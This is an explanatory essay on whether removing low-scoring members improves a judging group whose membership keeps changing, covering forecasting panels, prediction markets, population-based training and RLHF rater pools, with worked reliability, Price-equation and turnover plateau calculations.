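# Why selecting the best judges may not improve a group whose membership keeps changing

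## How selection is supposed to improve a group's judgment

Some groups exist to produce judgments, such as a panel that forecasts elections or a team of people who grade an AI system's answers. Somebody then combines the members' opinions into one. A common way to improve such a group is to score each member's judgments and favor the members who score well. It is less clear that this works when members keep coming and going.

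Suppose a firm has a panel of 20 forecasters. Each member gives a probability for events such as a rise in interest rates, and the firm acts on the median. Every quarter the firm drops the two members with the worst scores and recruits two replacements. After three years it has dropped 24 people, more than the panel's 20 seats, but its median forecast is no better than at the start.

A group's aggregate judgment is the single answer it produces from its members' answers. For this panel, it is the median. Selection is any rule that gives better-scoring members more influence, which this firm does by removing lower-scoring members. Turnover is the replacement of members who leave or are removed, and an entrant is a member who has just joined and has little or no record. The firm removes and replaces a tenth of the panel each quarter, not counting resignations.

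Forecasting groups often measure accuracy by the Brier score, the mean squared error of probability forecasts. For N questions,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Somebody who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, the mark that Lehmann (2025), in *Forecasting skill of a crowd-prediction platform*, assigns to a random guesser. Honesty pays under this score. If an event has probability p and the forecaster reports q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so she does best by reporting q = p. The term p(1 − p) is out of her hands, and it is largest for events near 50%. A panel can therefore get better and still post a worse score in a quarter with harder questions.

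### Weighting, copying, and hiring and removal

A group can favor its better members in three ways. It can give their answers more weight, replace worse members with copies of better ones, or hire good members and remove bad ones. These methods overlap, because removing a member amounts to giving her answers zero weight. The forum post *wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best* asks whether a few accomplished forecasters would beat the median of the whole crowd. Relying on only those few is an extreme case, since everyone else gets zero weight.

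Weighting suits forecasting platforms, websites where people give probabilities for questions with a checkable answer and are scored once the answer is known. According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, anyone can sign up to that platform and nobody stakes money; forecasters compete for leaderboard places, medals and cash prizes. Metaculus aggregates their judgments with a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. This doesn't select for skill, since a poor forecaster who updated this morning can count for more than a good one who last updated in the spring. Metaculus also used to publish a forecast that weighted users by their track records, but deprecated it in November 2024. INFER, a program that collected forecasts for US policymakers, started with a plain mean, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* (2022) said the operators planned to shift weight over time toward the people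 with the best records. INFER was later replaced by a program at RAND, a research organization, and RAND has since closed that program.

A prediction market weights people's judgments by how much money they stake on them. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. The price is the aggregate judgment, so a contract at 60 cents implies a probability of about 60%. Trading on the markets registered with the US derivatives regulator, the CFTC, exceeded $25 billion in 2025, according to its *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026). Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July*, attributed most of the growth on Kalshi and Polymarket in those months to sports.

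Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, worked out how this weighting operates when every trader follows the Kelly rule, that is, stakes the fraction of her money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. In their model the price is exactly the wealth-weighted average of the traders' beliefs:

price = Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here wᵢ is trader i's share of all the money and pᵢ is her probability. If the event happens, her share becomes wᵢpᵢ divided by the price, so she gains if her probability was higher than the price implied. Suppose two traders each hold half the money, and one gives the event a probability of 80% and the other 40%. The price is 60 cents. If the event happens, the first trader ends up with two thirds of the money. If each trader then gives the next event the same probability she gave this one, its price will be about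 67 cents, because the first trader now holds more of the money. Real traders may not follow the Kelly rule, so the formula is only a guide to real markets.

Population-based training, a method for training many AI models side by side, selects by copying. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a way to tune hyperparameters, the settings that govern how a model learns, such as the size of each learning step. Each model trains with its own settings. From time to time, the program measures every model's performance, replaces a lagging model with a copy of a better one, and changes the copy's settings slightly at random before training continues. The altered copies are the new entrants, and unlike most human recruits, they start at the better model's level of performance.

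The usual output is the single model with the highest score, though a designer could instead let the surviving models vote. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) applies the population approach to language models. In *The View from Nowhere* (2026), AI agents modify themselves over successive generations, and only the agent with the best score on 60 tasks goes on to the final tests.

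In a pool of raters, selection naturally takes the form of hiring and removal. A rater is a person, or a model in that role, who scores or compares AI outputs. Developers rely on raters when they train language models from human feedback, a process that *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank different outputs of a language model. Second, the developers combine the rankings where several raters ranked the same output. Third, they use the rankings to train a reward model, which can score any output. Fourth, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher. In the common version, each rater sees two answers and picks the better one. According to the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), such comparisons avoid the problem of inconsistent reward values, and the reward model saves money by reducing the need for human feedback.

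The reward model is the aggregate judgment in this setting, a single function fitted to many people's choices and used to represent them all. Not every developer builds one. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes direct preference optimization as a standard alternative for models with downloadable weights. This method trains the language model directly on the raters' choices, so their combined judgment exists only inside the finished model. Either way, whoever runs the pool can test applicants and dismiss raters whose choices often disagree with answers that experts have checked. Forecasting platforms can also hire, as Metaculus does when it recruits its paid "Pro Forecasters" mainly from the users with the best track records.

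The aggregation method determines how much influence a new member has and how long that influence lasts after she leaves. With a plain median, a member has a full vote from her first day and loses it when she leaves. Metaculus gives the example of a question with forecasts of 80%, 60% and 20%. When the forecaster at 60% withdraws, the median drops from 60% to 50% without any news about the event. In a market, a new trader's influence depends on how much money she brings, regardless of her skill. In population-based training, a bad new member uses computing time but doesn't affect the output unless a faulty score ranks it first. A rater who has resigned still influences every new reward model trained on her comparisons.

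### The argument in four premises

The case for selection comes down to four premises:

1. Members differ lastingly in skill.
2. Scores find the skilled members before they leave.
3. Entry and exit do not undo the gain.
4. Better members give a better aggregate judgment.

If all four hold, selection improves the aggregate judgment over time.

Selection cannot improve a group whose members differ only by luck, because the two worst scorers in a quarter would be a random pair. Metaculus holds that prediction is both a lasting talent and a skill that people can develop through practice and feedback. Practice helps the members who stay, but it complicates removal, because a firm that drops a weak newcomer also loses whatever she would have learned.

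A group can't select on lasting differences between forecasters until their scores show those differences. Forecasters on INFER had no accuracy score until a question had an answer, which takes up to three years if the event is three years away. Metaculus describes its scores as an increasingly good measure of a forecaster when they cover many topics over a long period, but many members of a group with high turnover don't stay that long. The firm with 20 forecasters has to decide after one quarter, perhaps on ten questions. A market also moves money to traders before their skill is clear, because a lucky bet pays off just as a skilled one does.

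Even if scores measure skill perfectly, the group still has to replace the people who leave. Suppose the firm drops two members of its 20-person panel, who have an average Brier score of 0.30, and replaces them with two entrants who will average 0.22. In the same quarter, two of its best members, at 0.15, leave for better jobs, and the firm fills their seats from the same source. Those two seats get worse by 0.07 each while the other two improve by 0.08 each, so the average across the panel improves by only 0.001. As the panel improves, ordinary recruits compare less and less well with the people they replace. Average skill reaches a plateau when the loss from turnover equals the gain from selection.

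The last step is to infer that better members make a better group. A median does well partly because individual errors offset one another, and Metaculus notes that this happens only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way. A firm that keeps its best scorers may end up with people who read the same reports and go wrong on the same questions. The median may then be no better than before, even though each new member is better than the person she replaced. In population-based training, better members almost automatically give a better result, because the group's output is one of its members, but the score used to select them can still be flawed.

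If the premises hold, the group's judgment will improve, but it can also improve when they don't, because members learn or recruits happen to get better from year to year. Whether the group's score rises or stays flat is therefore weak evidence of whether selection works.

### Three failures that look alike

The firm's panel had the same score at the end of three years as at the start. This has at least three possible explanations. Selection may never have worked, for instance because a quarter's scores were mostly luck. Each round of removals may have raised the average before the loss of good members, or a run of weak recruits, lowered it again. Or the firm may have started dropping its worst scorers well before the record begins, so that the panel had already improved and levelled off by then.

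Distinguishing these requires a neutral comparison, in which the same group has the same turnover but no selection. For the firm, this means running a second panel whose members are equally good at the outset. This panel answers the same questions, loses as many people each quarter and recruits from the same source, but it draws lots to decide which two members to drop. If it dropped nobody, the two panels would differ in turnover as well as selection, and the firm could not tell which made the difference.

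Researchers who simulate evolution use the same device. *An Ecolab Perspective on the Bedau Evolutionary Statistics* describes a "neutral shadow model" that is as similar as possible to the original but has no selection. The program runs a shadow population alongside the real one and randomly assigns the real population's changes to the shadow species, so that in the long run each shadow species behaves like an average species.

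The table uses invented Brier scores to illustrate what the firm would see. Each cell gives the median forecast's score when selection began, at the start of the three-year record and at the end of that record. The questions are equally hard throughout.

| History | Panel with selection | Neutral comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Selection never worked | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 |
| Turnover cancelled the gain | 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.20, 0.22, 0.23 |
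| The panel reached a plateau | 0.23, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.23, 0.23, 0.23 |

In every row, the panel's three-year record starts and ends at 0.20. The gap between the two panels at the end of the record shows whether selection contributed anything, but it is 0.03 in both the second and third histories. To tell those two apart, the firm has to check how the neutral panel has changed since selection began. The neutral panel got worse if turnover was cancelling the gain from selection, and stayed the same if the selected panel had reached a plateau.

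The test is expensive because the firm has to pay 20 more forecasters and put up with the bad ones among them, but the right response depends on the result. If selection never worked, the firm should judge people on longer records or stop dropping them. If turnover cancelled the gain, the money is better spent on recruitment and on keeping the best members. If the panel is at its plateau, the removals keep it there, and a manager who ends them because scores have stopped rising can expect the median to move back toward 0.23.

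## Telling skilled judges from lucky ones

The firm's quarterly removals make sense only if some of its 20 forecasters are persistently better than others and about ten questions are enough to identify them.

### Skill, score and luck

A member's true skill is the average score she would get over an endless supply of similar questions. Her measured score is her average on the questions she has actually answered, so it contains an error, much of it luck:

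measured score = true skill + error

Score accuracy, written ρ, is the correlation between members' measured scores and their true skill. Its square is the reliability of the score, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in skill:

reliability = ρ² = variance of true skill / (variance of true skill + variance of error)

Researchers can't observe true skill, but they can estimate the reliability of members' scores by splitting each member's questions at random into two halves and correlating the two sets of scores. Luck on one half is unrelated to luck on the other, so only real differences between members make the halves agree.

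Members with extreme scores tend to land closer to the average next time, because luck helped to make their scores extreme and luck does not carry over. This is regression to the mean, and reliability determines its size:

expected next score = group mean + reliability × (past score − group mean)

Suppose the panel averages a Brier score of 0.20, the two worst members score 0.26, and the reliability is 0.34. If those two stayed, they would probably score about 0.22 next quarter. If the firm replaces them with two average forecasters, the scores for those two seats appear to improve by 0.06, but the replacements account for only 0.02 of that.

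Longer records are more reliable. Averaging over n similar questions leaves the differences in skill as they were and divides the variance of the error by n, provided that luck on one question is independent of luck on the next. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

reliability = n·a / (1 + (n − 1)·a)

The table sets a, the reliability of a single question, at 0.05, so 95% of the variation between members on any one question is noise. The last column shows how far the true skill of the two worst scorers on a panel of 20 falls below the panel's mean, in standard deviations, assuming skill and luck both follow a bell curve.

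| Questions answered | Reliability | Score accuracy (ρ) | True skill of the two worst scorers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.75 below |
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.96 below |
| 20 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.17 below |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.50 below |

With perfect scores the last figure would be 1.64, so a firm that judges people on five questions gets less than half of what removal could achieve, even before counting the cost of replacing the people it removes. Waiting for longer records helps only if members stay. A forecaster who answers ten questions a quarter needs ten quarters to answer 100. If a tenth of the panel leaves each quarter regardless of skill, about 35% of entrants last that long, and if a fifth leaves, about 11% do.

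### Whether skill lasts

The Good Judgment Project was a research team in a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for geopolitical events, answering over 100 questions in each season of about nine months. After each season, the organizers invited the top 2% in each experimental group to work as "superforecasters" in the next one. If those rankings had been due to luck, the superforecasters would have fallen back to the average. *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers and colleagues, 2015) found that the superforecasters stayed highly accurate across hundreds of questions, two years in a row.

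But besides selecting the superforecasters, the organizers had put them together in elite teams, whose members were more likely than other forecasters to share news and question one another, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) lists cognitive ability, teamwork and training in probabilistic reasoning among the main predictors of accuracy. Mellers and colleagues conclude that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". A neutral comparison would have put randomly chosen forecasters into equally good teams.

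The project's other figures suggest how much skill persists without such help. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations between forecasters' ranks in one season and the next. They were 0.37 and 0.44 where people stated probabilities, and 0.25 and 0.18 in the project's prediction markets, which ranked people by earnings. At a correlation of 0.4, forecasters from the top 2% would on average finish the next season about one standard deviation above the mean, ahead of roughly five in six of their peers. That is some way below the top 2%, so working in elite teams probably accounted for part of the top forecasters' later success.

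Skill looks steadier over a shorter span. Atanasov and Himmelstein randomly split the questions answered by each of 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone into two halves of about 21. Accuracy on the two halves correlated at 0.74. Running the Spearman–Brown formula backwards from that figure gives a single-question reliability of about 0.12. The same calculation for two groups in a later tournament gives about 0.07 and 0.04. These estimates are rough because people answered very different numbers of questions, but they suggest that 0.05 is realistic.

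The drop from 0.74 within the same period to about 0.4 between seasons matters for any group that relies on old records. Atanasov and Himmelstein take it to mean that skill assessments become less reliable with time. Some of the drop may come from the leaderboards, which gave forecasters the median score on questions they skipped and so narrowed the differences between their scores. But if people's skill or effort changes, an old record is a less reliable guide to their current performance, however long it is.

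Professional economists are a harder test because they follow much the same data. In one family of economic models, forecasters disagree at any given moment because news reaches them at different times or in garbled form, but nobody is systematically better over the years. *All Forecasters Are Not the Same* (Rich and Tracy, 2024) describes how the evidence has shifted. In 2012, D'Agostino, McQuinn and Whelan repeatedly reshuffled the forecasts in a US survey at random among its participants and compared the real track records with the shuffled ones. A small group did very poorly, but the best forecasters' records were hardly better than chance alone would produce. In 2020, Meyler found much the same in the European Central Bank's survey. But in 2023, Hounyo and Lahiri reran the US test with a method that allows for shocks, such as recessions, that throw off everybody's forecasts at once,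 and they found clear differences in ability.

Rich and Tracy ran their own test on the European Central Bank's survey, a quarterly panel with about 55 respondents at a time, using the rounds from 1999 to 2018. For each regular participant they fitted a line:

her error = α + β × the panel's average error + noise

If forecasters are interchangeable, everyone has α = 0 and β = 1. The survey asks for both single figures and probability distributions for growth, inflation and unemployment, each at two horizons, which makes 12 sets of forecasts. Rich and Tracy rejected interchangeability in all but one set, the single-figure forecasts of inflation one year ahead.

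Yet few of these economists were consistently better than their colleagues. Most were relatively accurate in calm periods and relatively poor in volatile ones, or the reverse. Among 33 people forecasting growth a year ahead, the fitted lines rank one participant first when the panel's average error is a quarter of a percentage point, and 25th when it is four points. Another rises from 29th to first over the same range, and only one stays in the top six throughout. A firm that selects on a few quiet years may therefore drop the people it will need in a crisis, and a more reliable score from those same years would make that mistake more likely. The study also covers only participants who had made at least 50 forecasts of a given kind, which takes more than twelve years in a quarterly survey, longer than most groups can wait to judge a member.

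The steadiest performers on record do simpler work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) studied workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. The workers described parts of images, wrote questions and answers about images, or checked other workers' answers. The researchers counted an answer as correct if a majority of other workers accepted it, and their own check of 1,000 items agreed with the majority 98.2% of the time. They followed everyone who had completed at least 100 tasks, for three to nine months.

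| Task | Workers followed | Accuracy at start | Accuracy at end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

The typical worker's accuracy changed by only about three percentage points, so the stable averages were not mainly the result of some workers improving while others got worse. Because individuals were so steady, a short trial helped predict their later accuracy. Among question writers who completed at least 200 tasks, accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their work with an average error of 3.4 points, compared with 6.9 points for guessing that everyone would perform at the group's average. Each task contained 14 questions with answers, so the first five provided 70 in all.

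Hata and colleagues also tested whether workers did only as much as they needed to get paid. They randomly assigned 1,134 people to a checking task that required either 96% or 70% accuracy on hidden test items, and showed only some of them the requirement and their current rating. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. The strict requirement did change who stayed. Of 267 workers who faced the 96% mark and could see their rating, 200 quit once they fell below it. The long-run figures also cover only workers who had passed the site's approval screen and then chose to stay, so a manager can't use them to judge how steady the average applicant would be.

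### Finding skill in time

A group with high turnover needs to spot its good members within weeks or months. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, faced this problem in a later US government tournament. The tournament randomly assigned forecasters to research teams, and each team had them for only one season of six to eight months. The first season included 326 volunteers who had made at least five forecasts, on a total of 188 questions. Before starting, they spent about 51 minutes on tests of reasoning, thinking style and political knowledge.

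Together with age, gender and education, the tests explained 14% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. Himmelstein and colleagues then added each person's track record, updating it after every ten resolved questions, and predicted accuracy on the remaining questions. Past performance was already the stronger predictor after 20 resolved questions. After 80, the best model explained 57% of the differences.

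Until about 40 questions had resolved, however, the number of forecasts a volunteer had made predicted her later accuracy better than her scores did. The average volunteer answered only 14 questions all season, so an early score might rest on just a few. In the second season the team recruited 547 paid workers, who had to make at least five forecasts a week. Their activity varied less, and from the start their scores predicted later accuracy better than their activity did. In both seasons, giving more weight to people with higher estimated skill improved the crowd's forecasts, and most of that benefit came from having any valid estimate of skill at all.

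Scores of this kind can't be used when questions take years to resolve. Atanasov and Himmelstein group the alternatives into families by the information they use. The table gives an example from each family and its absolute correlation with accuracy among their 515 forecasters. Where a measure depends on particular questions, the correlation is with accuracy on other questions.

| Family | Example | Correlation | Needs resolved questions? |
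|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Past scores | 0.74 | Yes |
| Intersubjective | Closeness to the crowd's forecast | 0.60 | No |
| Behavioral | Changing forecasts in small steps | 0.45 | No |
| Dispositional | Tests of reasoning ability | 0.27 | No |
| Expertise | Political knowledge test | 0.10 | No |

Accuracy was almost unrelated to holding an advanced degree (a correlation of 0.01) and entirely unrelated to how people rated their own expertise. A firm that uses credentials and confidence to choose among people like these is choosing more or less at random.

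The intersubjective measure in the table is a proxy score, a Brier score with the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome. It works because the crowd is usually more accurate than most of its members, so people whose forecasts are close to the crowd's tend to be accurate too. It can be calculated as soon as several people have answered. Even when Atanasov and Himmelstein used only each person's first forecast on a question, the correlation was 0.52. They expect such scores to be the most useful kind in a tournament on threats to human survival, where some questions may stay open for a century.

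Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, used the same idea to choose whose forecasts to use. On 14 sets of human forecasts, they ranked people by comparing their answers with other people's, without using any outcomes. For each question, they then combined only the forecasts of the top 10% or the top ten people, whichever was more. The combined forecasts were consistently more accurate than those from four existing methods that also don't use outcomes, including the plain average. The researchers tried five ways of scoring people against their peers and found no significant difference between them.

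Better entry tests would help even before a recruit has made any forecasts. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75% of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. This is far more than the tests in the tournament explained, though the comparison is between different tests and different forecasters. According to a commentary also titled *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, the test is especially good at identifying the worst forecasters. This makes it more useful to a firm for keeping weak recruits off its panel than for finding superforecasters.

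### Easy questions, late forecasts and copied answers

A forecaster can build a good record without good judgment by choosing questions with near-certain answers, waiting until the outcome is almost clear, or copying what everyone else thinks. These habits can persist from season to season, so a high correlation between seasons doesn't rule them out.

Question choice is the easiest to correct. The usual method is to take each forecaster's score on a question, subtract the other forecasters' average and divide by the spread of their scores, so that nobody gains an advantage from easy questions. The 0.74 correlation between halves already includes this correction. Himmelstein and colleagues also tried item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong forecasters from weak ones. Their version, which also accounted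 for timing, produced the model that explained 57% of the differences after 80 questions, compared with 34% for simple comparison within questions. But the method needs a lot of data. In the Good Judgment Project, where most people skipped most questions, Atanasov and Himmelstein found that its estimates correlated at only 0.30 with ordinary accuracy, and they consider the simpler scores more practical for open tournaments.

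Late forecasts are a more serious problem, because forecasting gets easier as the deadline approaches. The Good Judgment Project limited the benefit of waiting by scoring people for every day a question was open. A forecast counted until the forecaster changed it, and she received the median score of her peers for the days before her first forecast. Atanasov and Himmelstein also checked first forecasts separately. The accuracy of first forecasts correlated at 0.62 with overall accuracy on other questions, so late updating cannot be the whole explanation, though it does seem to be part of it. Accuracy was more repeatable on people's last forecasts than on their first, at 0.83 against 0.68, perhaps because some people reliably put more work into updating. This diligence is valuable to a panel, but a member can lose it much faster than she loses her ability to reason, for instance when her pay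 is cut.

Copying is the hardest problem to detect. Someone who repeats the consensus gets a respectable Brier score and an excellent proxy score while adding nothing to the group. The 515 forecasters worked outside teams, which limits copying in that sample but doesn't rule it out. A contribution score addresses copying more directly. It measures how much less accurate the group's aggregate judgment becomes without a given member. Atanasov and Himmelstein give the example of 20 equally skilled forecasters, 19 of whom make the same forecast while one makes a very different one. The 19 may all be relying on the same information, and the other forecaster may know something they don't. An ordinary accuracy score gives all 20 the same rating, and a proxy score ranks the dissenter last.

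In the European Central Bank's survey, however, Rich and Tracy found that participants whose forecasts were further from the consensus were less accurate on average. A firm that drops its outliers will mostly lose weaker forecasters, but it will sometimes lose the one member who would have been right when everyone else was wrong.

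## The arithmetic of selection, entry and exit

Even if the firm can identify some of its weaker forecasters from its scores, premise 3 holds only if resignations and recruitment don't cancel the whole gain from dropping them. Biologists have methods of accounting for such changes in animal populations, and economists have methods of doing so in industries. These methods need little change to fit a panel of judges.

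### The Price equation

Suppose the firm can rate the skill of each of its 20 forecasters exactly, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average is 60. Over one year, the firm drops two members, who average 36, and three others, who average 66, resign. The remaining 15 average 62 and improve to 63 with practice. Five new members, who average 55, then join, which brings the panel's average to 61.

The Price equation splits a change like this into a part due to selection and a part due to everything else. George Price, a chemist who had taken up evolutionary theory, first published it in 1970. In the form given by Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, it is:

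change in average = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

Here z is a member's skill at the start, Δz is the change in that skill, and w is the member's share of the group at the end divided by their share at the start. Cov is the covariance across members. The equation follows from these definitions. The new average skill is the average of w × (z + Δz). Subtracting the old average of z leaves the covariance and the second term, because w averages 1.

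Biologists usually apply the equation to parents and offspring, but it doesn't require reproduction. Mann (2025), in *The Price Equation Since Price*, repeats Price's example of a shopper who picks the good apples from a grocer's stock. A chosen apple's only descendant is itself, and the same is true of a forecaster who stays on the panel. Before the firm recruits anyone, w is 20/15 for each of the 15 who stay and 0 for each of the five who leave. The covariance is then 2 points, the difference between the stayers' average of 62 and the whole panel's 60. Practice adds 1 point through the second term, so the average reaches 63. The same definition of w covers selection by weighting. In the market with two traders, the trader closer to the truth went from half the money to two thirds, so her w was 4/3.

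Recruits don't fit, because they descend from nobody on the old panel. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith (2009), in *Generalization of the Price Equation for Evolutionary Change*, extended the equation to cover migration and other cases where the links between old and new members are incomplete. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, gives a simpler version, in which a fraction p of the new group has no ancestors in the old one:

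change in average = (1 − p) × (the two Price terms) + p × (entrants' average − old average)

For the firm, p is 0.25. The first part is 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 points and the second is 0.25 × (55 − 60) = −1.25 points. They add up to the actual rise of 1 point.

Some critics call the Price equation empty, like a footballer's explanation that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing but argues that it is valuable because it defines selection precisely. A precise definition is enough to divide up last year's change. Frank points out that forecasting next year's change requires further information about who will stay and what their successors will be like.

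### Separating stayers, entrants and leavers

Economists ask a similar question about industries, where productivity can rise because firms improve or because weak firms close. Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes productivity decomposition with entry and exit*, divide the change into three parts:

change in average = change among stayers + entrants' share × (entrants − stayers) + leavers' share × (stayers − leavers)

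The comparison with entrants uses the stayers' level at the end, and the comparison with leavers uses the stayers' level at the start. For the panel:

| Part | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Stayers | 63 − 62 | +1.0 |
| Entrants | 0.25 × (55 − 63) | −2.0 |
| Leavers | 0.25 × (62 − 54) | +2.0 |
| Total | | +1.0 |

The leavers' part combines a gain of 2.6 points from dropping the two weak members with a loss of 0.6 from the three resignations. The entrants offset this 2-point gain, so the changes in membership had no net effect and the panel's whole improvement came from practice. A manager who saw only the rise from 60 to 61 might well credit the dismissals.

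Frank's version attributes a loss of 1.25 points to the entrants instead of 2, because it compares them with the old panel. Melitz and Polanec prefer their own comparison because it measures the entrants' practical effect on the panel's average, which would have been 63 without them and is 61 with them.

The choice of what to compare entrants with can even change the sign of their measured contribution. Melitz and Polanec applied their method to Slovenian manufacturing from 1995 to 2000, when output per worker rose by 50.3 log points (a scale on which the contributions add up). Surviving firms contributed 44.9 points, exits added 7.7 and entrants subtracted 2.3. An older method, which compares entrants with the 1995 average, puts their contribution at plus 9.9 points. The entrants were more productive than the firms of 1995 but less productive than the survivors of 2000. Similarly, if all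 the members of a panel are learning, comparing recruits with an old average can make it look as if they have improved the panel when they haven't.

Melitz and Polanec weight each firm by its size, so their method also works for a group that weights its members unequally. They split the stayers' contribution into a change in the unweighted average and a change in how closely weight follows skill. In Slovenia, the shift of employment toward more productive survivors accounted for 12 of the 44.9 points.

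### The plateau

To look ahead, the firm needs a model of each round. Let M be the panel's average skill, σ the standard deviation of skill among members, and E the average skill of entrants. In each round the firm removes the lowest-scoring share s. Some of the survivors then leave at random, and entrants fill all the empty seats. The replacement share r includes both removals and random departures.

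If scores follow a bell curve, the bottom tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations below the mean, so removing it raises the average score of the remaining nine tenths by 0.1 × 1.755 / 0.9, or 0.195 standard deviations. This gain is the selection intensity, i, and it is slightly lower in a group as small as 20.

Only part of the rise in scores is a rise in skill. Animal breeders have the same problem, because some of a prize cow's advantage comes from good feed and will not pass to her calves. Frank shows how their standard rule follows from the Price equation:

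response to selection = selection differential × heritability

The selection differential is the advantage of the chosen parents, and heritability is the share of the variation that can be passed on. For the panel, reliability (ρ²) takes the place of heritability. Scores have a spread of σ/ρ, so the selection differential is i × σ/ρ. Multiplying this by ρ² shows that the removals raise average skill by iρσ.

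Random departures leave the expected average where it is. The entrants then pull it toward their own level:

M′ = (1 − r)(M + iρσ) + rE

The average stops changing when M′ equals M, which happens at

M* = E + ((1 − r)/r) × iρσ

This is the plateau. The table uses s = 0.1 and a score accuracy (ρ) of 0.5, which corresponds to six or seven questions per member under the earlier assumptions.

| Share replaced per round (r) | Share of survivors who leave by choice | Plateau above entrants | Rounds to get halfway there |
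|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.88σ | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.23σ | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.56 | 0.065σ | 1 |

If σ is 0.02 on the Brier scale, the three plateaus correspond to gains of about 0.018, 0.005 and 0.001. Random turnover can make the gain too small to notice, but cannot eliminate it. Without selection, the same panel with the same turnover would settle at E, so the second term of the formula is the gap between the panel and this neutral comparison.

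For a firm in the middle row, perfect scores would double the plateau to 0.46σ. Halving resignations would lower r to 0.2 and raise the plateau to 0.39σ, which is nearly as high and probably easier to achieve. Better recruits would raise the plateau by as much as they raise E.

Removing more people also raises the plateau, up to a point. If a fifth of the survivors resign each round, the plateau rises from 0.25σ when the firm drops a tenth of its members to about 0.32σ when it drops a quarter. After that it falls, because the firm is replacing too many people it has already tested with people it hasn't. Staiger and Rockoff (2010), in *Searching for Effective Teachers with Imperfect Information*, recommend a strict rule for schools, but one that waits for better evidence. Schools would watch new teachers for their first few years and then keep only the best. *Evaluating the Crowd with Confidence*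 (2014) is more cautious with paid online workers, and considers evicting only those whose error rate exceeds the limit even after subtracting a margin for uncertainty. When it compares eviction rules, it assigns a penalty of 5 to losing a worker who errs 10% of the time, and only 3 to ending up with one who errs 30% of the time.

### How far to trust the model

Simulated workforces follow a similar curve. Scullen, Bergey and Aiman-Smith simulated companies that fire their lowest-rated employees every year, where some employees also leave voluntarily and the ratings are imperfect. According to the press release on Newswise, the workforce's average potential rose by about 16% a year for the first two years, 2% in the sixth and 1% in the tenth, and stopped rising after the twentieth. The workforce ended up better than it began in every scenario.

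A fixed standard gives a different kind of plateau. *CLAMShell* (2015) describes a system that uses paid online workers to label data quickly, and replaces any who are significantly slower than a set limit. Suppose a share q of all available workers is too slow. If the system detects every slow worker and replaces each with a random recruit, slow workers still fill a fraction q of those places after one round, q² after two, and so on. The pool's average speed therefore approaches that of the workers who meet the limit, and removals fall towards zero. In simulation, the time to finish a batch of tasks nearly halved within 15 to 20 batches.

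That derivation assumes nobody leaves by choice. If a share c of the acceptable workers also leaves each round, the share who are too slow settles at qc / (1 − q + qc) instead of zero. With half of all recruits too slow and a fifth of the acceptable workers leaving each round, one worker in six is too slow at any time and due to be removed in the next round.

The panel's plateau formula makes stronger assumptions. It treats each stayer's skill as constant, which suits the steady online workers followed by Hata and colleagues better than people who are learning a hard task. If stayers improve by an amount L per round, L is added to iρσ in the formula, and turnover reduces the gains from practice and selection by the same proportion. The formula also assumes new scores of the same accuracy every round, although a firm that keeps old records would know more about its long-serving members.

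It also holds σ fixed, which makes it too optimistic when turnover is low. Removing low scorers narrows the spread of skill, so the next round of removals raises average skill by less. With s = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, the first removals cut the variance of skill among those who remain by about 7%. Entrants restore some of the spread, so the error is small if there are many of them. When r is 0.1, a calculation that updates the spread each round puts the panel about 0.49σ above its entrants after ten rounds, compared with 0.57σ if the spread stays fixed. In the very long run the error reverses. If nobody resigned and skill never faded, exceptional members would accumulate and raise the panel past 0.88σ, but that would take more than 40 rounds, or over ten years of quarterly reviews.

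### When good members leave

Resignations do more damage if they take the best people. Suppose a share c of the survivors leaves, and these leavers are better than the surviving pool by δ on average. The people who stay then fall below the pool's average by cδ/(1 − c). The round gains nothing when the two effects are equal:

iρσ = cδ/(1 − c)

With s = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and c = 0.2, exact cancellation requires a δ of about 0.39σ, which isn't extreme. Suppose the fifth of the panel with the most outside job offers leaves each round. The top fifth of a bell curve averages 1.4 standard deviations above the mean, so a correlation of 0.28 between job offers and skill would be enough to produce this δ.

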